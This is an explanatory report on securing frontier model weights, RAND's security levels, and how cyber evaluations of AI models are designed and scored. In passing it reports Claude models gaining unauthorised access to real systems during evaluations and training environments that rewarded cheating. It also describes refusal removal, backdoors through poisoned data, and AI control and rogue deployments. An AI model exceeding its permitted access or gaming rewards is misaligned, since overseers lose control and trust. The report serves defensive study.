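# Cybersecurity as an AI safety priority: cyber evaluations and the protection of frontier model weights

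## What are model weights, cyber evaluations and security levels?

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Cybersecurity matters to the safety of these models in two ways. Developers have to protect the weights of their most capable models from theft, because whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Researchers also test how well the models can attack computer systems, because people could use a model that finds and exploits software flaws to do harm.

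### Weights and their size

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a scheme for combining them, called the architecture. Engineers fix the architecture before training begins. During training, a program feeds the model large amounts of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Whatever the model has learned of chemistry, French or programming is stored in the weights, not written in by programmers line by line.

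The US research organisation RAND (2024) singled out model weights for protection in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, because they are the product of everything expensive in AI development: computing power, training data and improvements in method. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both were frontier models, meaning they matched or exceeded the most capable models of their time.

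The file's size is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes. One trillion weights fill one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model on the scale of GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights of two bytes each, which fill 3.6 terabytes (2.88 × 10¹³ bits). The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from July 2026, gives 2.8 trillion parameters. These would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, but Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, reports a download of only 1.56 terabytes, because Moonshot stores the weights in a compact format that uses little more than half a byte for each.

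RAND counts this bulk as an advantage for the defender because a copy of several terabytes is easier to notice and block than a stolen document. Compression reduces that advantage. Brown and colleagues compressed a small open model from sixteen bits per weight to just over one, with a loss of 1.6 percentage points on a test of general knowledge, by allowing for some retraining after the theft. The model had 1.5 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of the number they assumed for GPT-4, so larger models may not compress by exactly the same ratio.

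### What a thief gains and still needs

To use stolen weights, a thief needs two other things, according to RAND, and the first is computing power to run the model. In 2024 RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), tokens being the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Getting started costs much more, because a model of this size has to fit into the memory of many chips at once. For Kimi K3, according to Yotta Labs, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised processors on which AI models run. That is more than a hobbyist could run at home, but it would hardly hinder a state or a company with a data centre. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether a takedown request can work. Such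 a request would not stop a government that runs a stolen model in its own buildings.

The thief also needs the model's architecture, but a developer can hardly rely on keeping it secret. The architecture is so much smaller than the weights that an engineer could memorize it, and many employees have to know it to do their jobs. RAND adds that a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

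A thief with those two things can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't supervise its use. Ordinary customers reach a model such as Claude through an application programming interface (API), which sends their requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can monitor the traffic, limit each account's requests, screen requests and answers with separate filter programs, and close accounts that break the rules. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, banned and reported accounts that had used the model in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic was able to discover this use partly because it runs the model on a closed system, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

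One safeguard does travel with the weights. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and that training is stored in the weights. But anyone who has the weights can change them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that removing refusals from models with public weights takes little expertise or money. OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests, but the paper reports that hundreds of versions without refusals have appeared since its release. People in the field call these versions "abliterated". CBS News found more than 8,000 models by searching for that word on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The count doesn't show how capable each model is, but it does show that removing refusals has become routine.

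A stolen model could be worse in this respect than a published one. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it trained the model to carry out malicious tasks to see how dangerous it would be in hostile hands. A developer that doesn't plan to publish a model has less reason to run that test.

### Open weights, and tampering

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and sells access, while an open-weight model has weights that anybody may download, run and alter. "Open-source" strictly means that a model's source code is published, although some models are open in both senses. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world at its release (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). Guarding a particular copy of the weights achieves nothing once they are public, so protection against theft makes sense only for closed weights. RAND leaves published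 models out of its analysis for this reason.

Running a model without the developer's controls also has legitimate uses. When AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation. CBS News reports that the safeguards of leading closed models had blocked the work because they misclassified the analysis of the attack as an attempted attack.

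Theft also differs from tampering. Stealing weights breaches confidentiality (keeping information secret), while tampering with a model breaches integrity (keeping information unaltered). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides integrity breaches into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A simple form of subversion is the backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until it receives a trigger phrase and then makes it do something harmful, such as write insecure code. In the most advanced form, which Banerjee and Aarne consider beyond current models, the model would pursue the attacker's aims without any trigger.

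Someone can tamper with a model without access to its weights. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million parameters and in models with 13 billion. Strict control of the developer's own systems helps against both theft and tampering, though RAND's security levels address only theft. Poisoned data gathered from the public internet calls for other defences, such as auditing the data and examining the finished model.

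### Attacks, tests and company policies

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of a system. It is the last stage of a theft, after the intruder has broken in and reached the weights. Many intrusions begin with a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about or has not fixed, and the name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to fix it. Prompt software updates fix known flaws but do not protect against zero-days, so a defender who expects zero-days needs more than one barrier.

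Insider threat is the risk from those who have legitimate access, such as a disgruntled employee, a researcher bribed by a foreign service, or a software agent that the company has allowed into its own systems. They can steal without exploiting a security flaw.

A cyber evaluation tests how well a model can carry out or help with computer attack or defence. The tasks range from short puzzles to simulated networks in which the model must complete many steps in sequence. Developers use the results in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that set the safeguards a model must have based on what it can do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The safeguards in such policies include security against theft, but RAND observed in 2024 that none of the policies yet set out concrete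 plans for it. RAND offered its own scale partly to fill that gap.

### RAND's five security levels

The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level corresponds to a class of attacking operation, from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. RAND defines each class by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report that extends the scale from weights to research know-how, reprints the full definitions, which the table summarizes.

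| Level | Class of attack it should withstand | Resources behind one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000; no prior infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000; own attack tools, no prior access | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
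| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major infrastructure; or an insider with far less money and skill but real access | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
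| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the strongest states care about most |

The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold again to OC5. By RAND's definition, the top states can mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, but an OC5 operation is rare even for them. OC3 includes both criminal gangs and senior researchers with a grudge, who have little in common. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, though the measures overlap only in part.

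No security level means complete safety. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attack, though at SL2 and SL4 only most such attacks. SL5 is defined more weakly, as a system that one could plausibly claim thwarts most top-priority operations. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

RAND sets a benchmark for each level, a list of the measures it estimates to be the minimum, including all those from lower levels. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels therefore describe the attacker more clearly than the defenses required, and work on specifying those defenses continues. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5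 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a standard for the highest level. RAND followed in August with *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which lists 262 controls that it considers feasible within six to twelve months.

The scale describes levels of protection but doesn't determine which level a given model needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out the measures an organisation would probably require if it wanted to secure something against an attacker of a certain strength. Whether it should want that protection depends on what the model can do and who would try to steal it. For example, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below SL3, a claim that Reuters could not verify. That figure described the strength of their defences but didn't establish whether they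 were adequate.

### How evaluations and weight security connect

Cyber evaluations help with the missing judgement because they measure abilities that a thief would acquire. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software or work its way through a company's network, anyone who steals its weights gains that skill and can remove the refusals that restricted it. A model that does better on these tests could therefore cause more harm if stolen.

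The same abilities also strengthen attackers who target the developer. In August 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarised Anthropic's findings on the criminal use of its models. One criminal ran Claude as an autonomous agent to steal data and extort victims, letting it choose which data to take and what ransom to demand. Another, with little technical skill, used it to build ransomware for sale. North Korean operatives used it to fraudulently obtain remote jobs at US technology companies, which is one way to become an insider. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, expects AI models to increasingly empower poorly resourced attackers.

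RAND's scale classifies attackers by the people, time and money they have. If a model can do the work of several skilled people, a small group with a small budget moves up a class. A developer that built its defences to SL2 then faces more OC3 attackers, even though its own systems have not changed.

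## Why did AI safety researchers come to treat information security as a priority?

AI safety researchers began asking for stronger security at AI companies years before those companies had a model whose theft would have been catastrophic. They expected more dangerous models to follow and feared that good defences would take longer to build than the models.

### How the priority grew, 2018 to 2026

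In February 2018 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, began looking for a full-time information security expert to help the organisations it funded. Sixteen months later it still had not found one. Two of its staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser, described the problem in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019; GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). They expected states and other attackers to target leading AI projects, and warned that theft could let malicious or careless groups deploy very powerful AI first. It could also intensify races between developers, leaving less time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that this was already a common view among people who had studied the question for several years.

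By 2022 people who had worked on security inside an AI company were arguing for its importance. In May, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) argued that better defences would ease competitive pressure on developers and make it harder for incautious groups to build powerful systems. Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic that year. In June 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, published an interview with Nova DasSarma, who was responsible for Anthropic's computer security. Her first reason for protecting model weights was their commercial value. She also worried that the models themselves could be dangerous if they ran code with network access before being tested.

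In a career review for 80,000 Hours, Jarrah Bloomfield argued that people concerned with catastrophic risk had underrated security jobs. He treated AI companies as one kind of employer with dangerous information to protect, alongside governments and researchers who handle harmful genetic sequences.

Companies and governments took up the subject in 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks. In the autumn, RAND released an interim version of its report on model weights, which listed about 40 distinct ways to steal them. Its co-author Sella Nevo said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he wasn't worried about the models of the day but found it plausible that models would matter greatly to national security within two years. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, told VentureBeat that he spent almost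 half his time protecting the file that held Claude's weights. A White House executive order that autumn required developers of certain powerful models to document how they protected the weights.

The argument reached a wider political audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He accused the leading American laboratories of treating security as an afterthought and warned that China could steal their research secrets as well as their weights. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name is weaker evidence of concern about information security than it may appear, because "security" here also covers weapons, crime and other threats to the public.

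80,000 Hours published a new review, *AI security*, in 2026. It opens with Anthropic's decision that April to delay the release of its Mythos model over cybersecurity risks. The review gives equal weight to preventing theft, stopping AI systems from subverting their developers' controls (which the field calls AI control), and checking that companies and states keep to agreements about AI. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security first among the areas that need rapid improvement, ahead of alignment and safeguards against misuse.

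Many of these sources come from the same small group of people. Ladish commented on Zabel and Muehlhauser's draft, worked at Anthropic, wrote the 2022 post with Lennart Heim and contributed to Bloomfield's review. Zabel and Muehlhauser had discussed their reasoning with staff at 80,000 Hours. The agreement among these sources shows that a few well-connected people were convinced early, but it adds little independent support for the argument.

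### The premises, and how well they hold up

Supporters of the priority rely on six claims, and some are much better supported than others.

**Stealing a model gives the thief its capabilities without its safeguards.** The thief could almost certainly remove the safeguards, since people already strip refusals from open models cheaply. In a February 2024 talk, which he published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish, who now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, argued that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be careful with it, so careful plans for using a powerful system would probably not survive its theft.

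How much harm follows depends on what the model can do. In 2023 Clinton agreed that the open models of the time did not pose the biggest risks. A Stanford policy brief quoted by VentureBeat found only limited evidence that open models added risk beyond that of closed models and older technology. The arrival of Mythos makes the concern more pressing. However, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that experts dispute the precise risks of its public version and that AI may not help attackers more than defenders.

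**Theft cannot be undone.** A developer can close a customer's account, but it can't recall a file from someone else's computer. The thief's advantage may still be temporary. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that a developer might have a better system by the time an attacker obtains the old one. A better system might help a state stay ahead of its rivals, but it would not remove a stolen model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

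**Theft erodes a lead that could be used for safety.** Karnofsky's case for imperfect security depends on the value of that lead. He expects that very powerful systems could accomplish a great deal in a few months, so he values defences even if they only delay theft by a state for that long. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a state would willingly pay a billion dollars for such a system. Karnofsky replied that difficult operations often fail, whatever their budget, and that a state has to consider what happens if it is caught.

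A lead only helps if the leader uses it, and security cannot guarantee that. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its main training environments for roughly a month in April to repair environments that rewarded cheating. This shows that a developer may slow part of its work for safety, but not that it would give up a large lead. A lead also depends on more than weights. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, leaked research methods can erode it too, and rivals may catch up without stealing anything.

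Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, lists two ways better security might also increase danger. It could concentrate power in the hands of whoever holds the protected system, or it could tempt a rival to strike first. She presents both as reasonable objections and does not try to settle them.

**Strong security takes years to build.** Citing RAND's work, Ladish said the research needed for SL5, the level meant to withstand the most capable states, might take as long as five years. His own guess was that it would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, though he warned that this figure was not well calibrated. A company that paid this would fall behind competitors that did not. He therefore thought commercial incentives might lead companies to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4, but not SL5.

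Some improvements come much faster. In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its systems, and by early summer most of the teams involved had met the targets it set for them. The premise is therefore much stronger for the top of RAND's scale than for the middle. Karnofsky similarly distinguishes research into new methods from getting companies to adopt measures that security engineers already know are needed.

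Wiblin asked DasSarma in 2022, and later Karnofsky, whether companies should avoid training models they cannot protect, given how far away the top level is. DasSarma agreed that the difficulty was a reason not to train such models, but expected people to build them anyway. He thought that detecting an attack in progress could at least keep a model contained for longer. Karnofsky answered that abstaining would work only if everyone in the world agreed to it forever. Both replies show why someone who expects people to train insecure models would still want better defences, though neither shows that training them is acceptable.

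**Pauses and treaties need systems that can be secured and verified.** A government that agrees to stop training large models will want to know that its rivals have stopped too. 80,000 Hours argues that without a way to check what others are building and running, the United States and China might keep racing because neither can trust the other. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested in 2019 that cryptography could let a project prove how it used its computing power without revealing everything else. Anthropic now says it wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

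This is a good reason to fund verification, but a less direct reason to guard weights. A company could keep its weights secure and still give outsiders no way to check what it trains. The two aims can also conflict. Open Philanthropy warns that tighter security will make it harder for independent evaluators to get access to models. Still, tamper-resistant hardware serves both aims, and limits on training depend on secure weights because they do little to restrain a state that can steal a finished model.

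**Few people know both fields.** Zabel and Muehlhauser blamed their failed search on the fact that good candidates could earn six or seven figures and manage large teams elsewhere. They also admitted that Open Philanthropy knew too little about security to judge applicants well. Clinton had the same difficulty in 2023. He told VentureBeat, "There are no AI security experts," so he looked for excellent security engineers who were willing to learn.

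Clinton's solution suggests that what is missing is mainly security skill. He had spent eleven years at Google before joining Anthropic. 80,000 Hours agrees that a security professional can learn the necessary AI more easily than an AI specialist can learn security. It is less clear that such recruits also need a prior commitment to reducing catastrophic risk. A reader of Bloomfield's review asked why organisations couldn't hire ordinary professionals and explain their concerns. In reply, another commenter described an altruistic company whose contractors wrote policies telling staff not to lose the company a sale, although sales were not why it wanted security. The anecdote illustrates how standard security practice can protect the wrong thing, though it does not prove a general need for mission-minded staff.

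### Securing models or testing them?

Agreement on these premises still leaves open which work should come first. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, which was online by February 2026, Chaver recommends five problems:

- protecting models from theft and tampering;
- controlling who may use them, to prevent misuse;
- verifying what computing power is used for;
- getting useful work safely from AI systems that nobody fully trusts;
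- detecting and stopping "rogue deployments", meaning AI systems that run without their owners' oversight.

She considers cyber evaluations important, but leaves them off the list because they already get comparatively good funding, talent and public attention. She expects the US government and an OpenAI fund to put more money into dealing with AI cyber capabilities, but doubts that anyone outside the AI safety community will work on containing rogue AI.

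Chaver estimated how many people contribute to each kind of work by listing organisations and counting their relevant staff. The table describes each group using her examples.

| Work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| SL5 implementation; rules requiring high security at developers | 30–40 |
| Filtering training data; studying sabotage during development | 30–50 |
| Checks on who uses models; hardware limits; keeping stolen models from running at scale | 2–10 |
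| Verifying what data centres train or run | 20–30 |
| Permissions for AI workers, and monitoring them inside a developer | 5–15 |
| Sandboxes, network monitoring and response plans for rogue deployments | 1–5 |
| Cyber benchmarks; decoy systems that attract AI attackers | 70–80 |

The figures support only part of Chaver's ranking. About twice as many people work on benchmarks and decoys as on SL5 and related rules. But her shortlist combines protection from theft and protection from tampering into one item, which has 60 to 90 contributors, about as many as the evaluations she considers well resourced. The severe shortages are in controlling access and containing AI systems. Chaver calls her investigation relatively shallow and says she probably missed independent and unpublished research.

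Her reasons also include the prospect of more concrete progress than in speculative parts of AI safety, because security problems are well defined and engineers have already developed many of the techniques. Security work would also remain useful if another kind of AI replaced today's language models. She concedes that a truly superintelligent system might evade any barrier, in which case only alignment would be worth working on.

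The first argument for evaluations is that they inform other decisions, including how strongly to protect a model. 80,000 Hours also wants cyber tests before release so that defenders have some warning of what they will face. Many people work on these tests, but Chaver's employer, writing as Open Philanthropy, judged that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them. Further training, or new tools and prompts, can change a model's performance after a test, which makes it hard to interpret present results or predict later ones.

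Chaver's argument is about where an additional person or grant would do the most good, so it is compatible with evaluations being indispensable. It also looks stronger since 30 July 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations, after someone mistakenly left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. People who evaluate capable models need secure containment themselves, and Chaver had counted very few people working on that.

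### What jobs, grants and staffing can show

Career advice has moved from Bloomfield's description of roles as underrated to the 2026 review's "Recommended" rating for AI security. 80,000 Hours says this rating means the career may be the best way for someone well suited to it to have a social impact. In March 2025, 91 of the 825 vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board, or 11 per cent, were related to information security. That figure covers only the posts one organisation chose to list at the time, and it does not separate jobs guarding model weights from other security work.

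The number of people has grown as well. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for security experts focused on catastrophic risk at roughly 3 to 15. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and that it was at least plausible it would exceed 75. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have made significant contributions to her shortlist, equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full time. The figures are not exactly comparable, because the forecast concerned demand for experts and Chaver counts contributors, but growth has at least matched the more cautious forecast.

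Ladish recalls that in 2022 he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team. He did not count DasSarma, who was responsible for the company's computer security and computing infrastructure in spring 2022. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen members and planned to double. Ladish still guessed that most AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3.

Grants are also hard to classify. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,077,350 for New York University to build a benchmark of how well AI agents carry out cyber operations, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Alex Leader, who leads the project, calls it a "defensive cybersecurity benchmark" in a funding application on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations. Someone tallying spending could therefore count the grant as money for measuring attackers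 or for helping defenders. Either way, Open Philanthropy has paid for evaluations, even though one of its employees ranks them lower.

The largest staffing figure comes from Anthropic, which said on 31 August 2026 that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers to security and safeguards, and paused most new product features. For comparison, the whole company had roughly 300 employees in late 2023. Pausing most feature development gives up something of commercial value, so it is better evidence of a changed priority than a policy document.

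But the reassignment was temporary, and it began in April, before the July disclosures. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* described it in the present tense, as if it were just beginning. Anthropic does not say how many of the 150 engineers worked on security as opposed to reliability or privacy, or how many stayed. Nor can readers tell from the number of engineers whether they worked on the right weaknesses. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where its models had gained unauthorised access.

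## What does a cyber evaluation measure, and how is one built?

A cyber evaluation measures how often a model completes a chosen set of tasks under chosen conditions. The tasks stand in for something researchers can't test directly, such as whether a criminal could use the model to break into a hospital's network. So before designers can judge what a score means for risk, they have to decide which attack worries them, what ability it would take, which tasks require that ability, how to score those tasks and how much help to give the model.

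### From a threat to a judgement

Designers of a cyber evaluation start with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what resources they have. Suppose the concern is a criminal with little training who targets small companies that are slow to install updates. This person can't turn a published description of a software flaw into a working attack, so the evaluation should test whether the AI model can. An intelligence service that wants to steal from an AI developer already employs people who can do this, so a useful test would measure whether the model can find unknown flaws or move through a guarded network unnoticed.

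The threat model also affects how to count successes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) classifies attackers partly by how long they will pursue a goal, because patient attackers can wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts. A model that succeeds once in ten tries could be very useful to a patient attacker but much less useful to one with only one chance.

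For the untrained criminal, suitable tasks would be to exploit known flaws in old versions of real programs, each running on an isolated machine. Scoring then requires evidence that only a successful attack could produce. Many tests hide a string of characters, called a flag, where the model can reach it only by breaking in. A short program can check the flag, which makes it practical to run thousands of attempts.

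A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to software, called a scaffold, that runs its commands on a computer and returns the results. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Elicitation means giving the agent the tools, prompts, time and computing budget it needs to show what it can do. If testers do this badly, a capable model gets a low score.

The last step is to judge what the results show, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed a whole simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems if given network access. It would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

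There is no accepted method for drawing a conclusion like this from a score. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research, lists frameworks that connect AI capabilities to real security outcomes as work still to be done. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, and they disclose that they could profit from some of their recommendations.

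### Questions and puzzles

The cheapest tests ask a model questions about security and compare its answers with a key. A model that does badly probably lacks the background knowledge for more difficult work. A good score is harder to interpret, because an attack also requires trying things, reading error messages and changing the approach. If each question offers four answers, guessing earns 25 per cent on average.

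Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles come from competitions in which teams look for weaknesses in small programs or sets of files and use them to retrieve flags. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They cover six categories, including cryptography, web security and forensics.

Most of these puzzles were too hard for 2024 models, so Zhang and colleagues also divided each one into subtasks, such as naming the file that contains the flaw. An agent that answers four of five subtask questions scores 0.8 on this measure, but an unguided attempt that fails to find the flag scores zero. The best of the eight models they tested solved only puzzles that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes.

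Solving a puzzle is good evidence of practical skill, because the flag is hard to find by luck. But puzzles are designed to be solvable, and each usually tests one skill in isolation. Cybench is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of the strongest models. AISI grades its own puzzles in four tiers, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", and Mythos succeeds in most attempts even at the top tier.

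### Flaws in real software

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses real programs, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. In the standard task, the agent gets the unrepaired source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The test programs include sanitizers, which are built-in checks that crash a program when it misuses its memory. An input passes if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

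CyberGym has four levels of difficulty, which correspond to different threats. At Level 0 the agent gets only the code, much like someone searching for unknown flaws. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, and Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed. At Level 3 the agent also sees the patch, like an attacker who studies a published update and then targets people who haven't installed it. The benchmark covers only memory errors, mostly in programs written in C and C++, and turning an input that crashes a program into an attack that takes control of it requires more work.

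*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications, taken from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs). The agent passes if it achieves any one of eight harmful outcomes, such as reading protected files, altering a database or logging in as the administrator. It gets a description of the flaw in the "one-day" setting but not in the "zero-day" setting. The term "zero-day" is slightly misleading here, since the flaws are already public and a newer model's training data may include descriptions of them.

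*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), one of several new benchmarks that year, starts where CyberGym ends. The agent is given an input that triggers a flaw and must find a way to use that flaw to run unauthorised code. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and 193 involve the core of the Linux operating system. Testers can switch standard defences on or off, and the main results come from runs with them off. When the researchers repeated the solved tasks with defences on, Mythos's 157 successes fell to 45.

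*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks in which an agent must find, trigger and repair a flaw, so it also measures repair, a skill that defenders need. *ExploitBench* (2026) scores how far an agent gets towards a working attack, instead of using a single pass mark. This helps with evaluating weaker models, which may get most of the way on many tasks and still score zero on a pass-or-fail test.

All of these benchmarks give the agent a particular piece of software to work on. They are good evidence of how well an agent handles software flaws, but an intruder also has to choose a target, move between machines and avoid detection.

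### Simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine skills across a network. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI reports how many attempts completed all the steps and how many steps the agent completed on average.

Long sequences are hard to complete because the chance of failure compounds with each step. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of success at each of 32 steps, and no retries, would finish only 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²). At 99 per cent per step, it would finish 72 per cent of the time. In practice, agents can retry, so a range also tests whether they notice a failed step and recover from it.

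Because the steps come in order, a model that gets stuck early can have later skills that the test doesn't reveal. Mythos did not finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI learned little about how well it could attack the industrial part. A later version finished both ranges, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The two ranges are now of little use for distinguishing between the strongest models.

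AISI's ranges have no defenders and do not penalise an agent for setting off an alarm. Each range is also a single invented company, so ten successful attempts would show that an agent can reliably beat that network, but not how it would do on others.

### Trials with people

Unlike the tests described so far, an uplift trial includes human attackers. It compares people who have a model with people who don't. AISI commissioned RAND to run one, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges based on three attack chains, and only half of them could use AI tools.

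Most differences between the groups were too small to be statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, and a trial can't detect uplift when both groups score close to zero.

The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Even if all 157 people had attempted the same challenge and about half had succeeded, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been roughly 16 percentage points either way, and wider for a subgroup such as novices.

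Trials can reveal things that automatic tests miss. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as the chatbots helping them get started, through some mix of basic skills and motivation. But trials take months, and models change in the meantime. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude agents with the capabilities available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and a little human help when a program froze. By the time RAND published the trial in May, its finding about 2025 chatbots was a poor guide to what a novice could do.

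### Counting repeated attempts

If a model has probability p of success in one attempt, it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time therefore succeeds at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. Which figure matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

AISI's first result for Mythos on "The Last Ones" was three successes in ten attempts. This gives only a rough estimate of p, the chance of success on a single attempt, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. At the low end, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be only about 50 per cent.

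The formula also assumes that p is the chance of success on a single task. Suppose a model averages 30 per cent on a benchmark because it always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven. Ten attempts at each task would still leave it at 30 per cent. Testers have to repeat each task and look at each task's results separately to tell this model from one with a 30 per cent chance on every task.

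A model's Cybench score can depend heavily on the rule for counting a puzzle as solved. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) ran 40 puzzles and counted one as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran 39, allowed three submissions per attempt and averaged the results of three attempts. A model with a 30 per cent chance of solving each puzzle in one attempt would score about 97 per cent under the first rule and about 30 per cent under the second.

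### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses ability in human working time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure for software tasks. Testers record how long skilled people take on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates its success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula as

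ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

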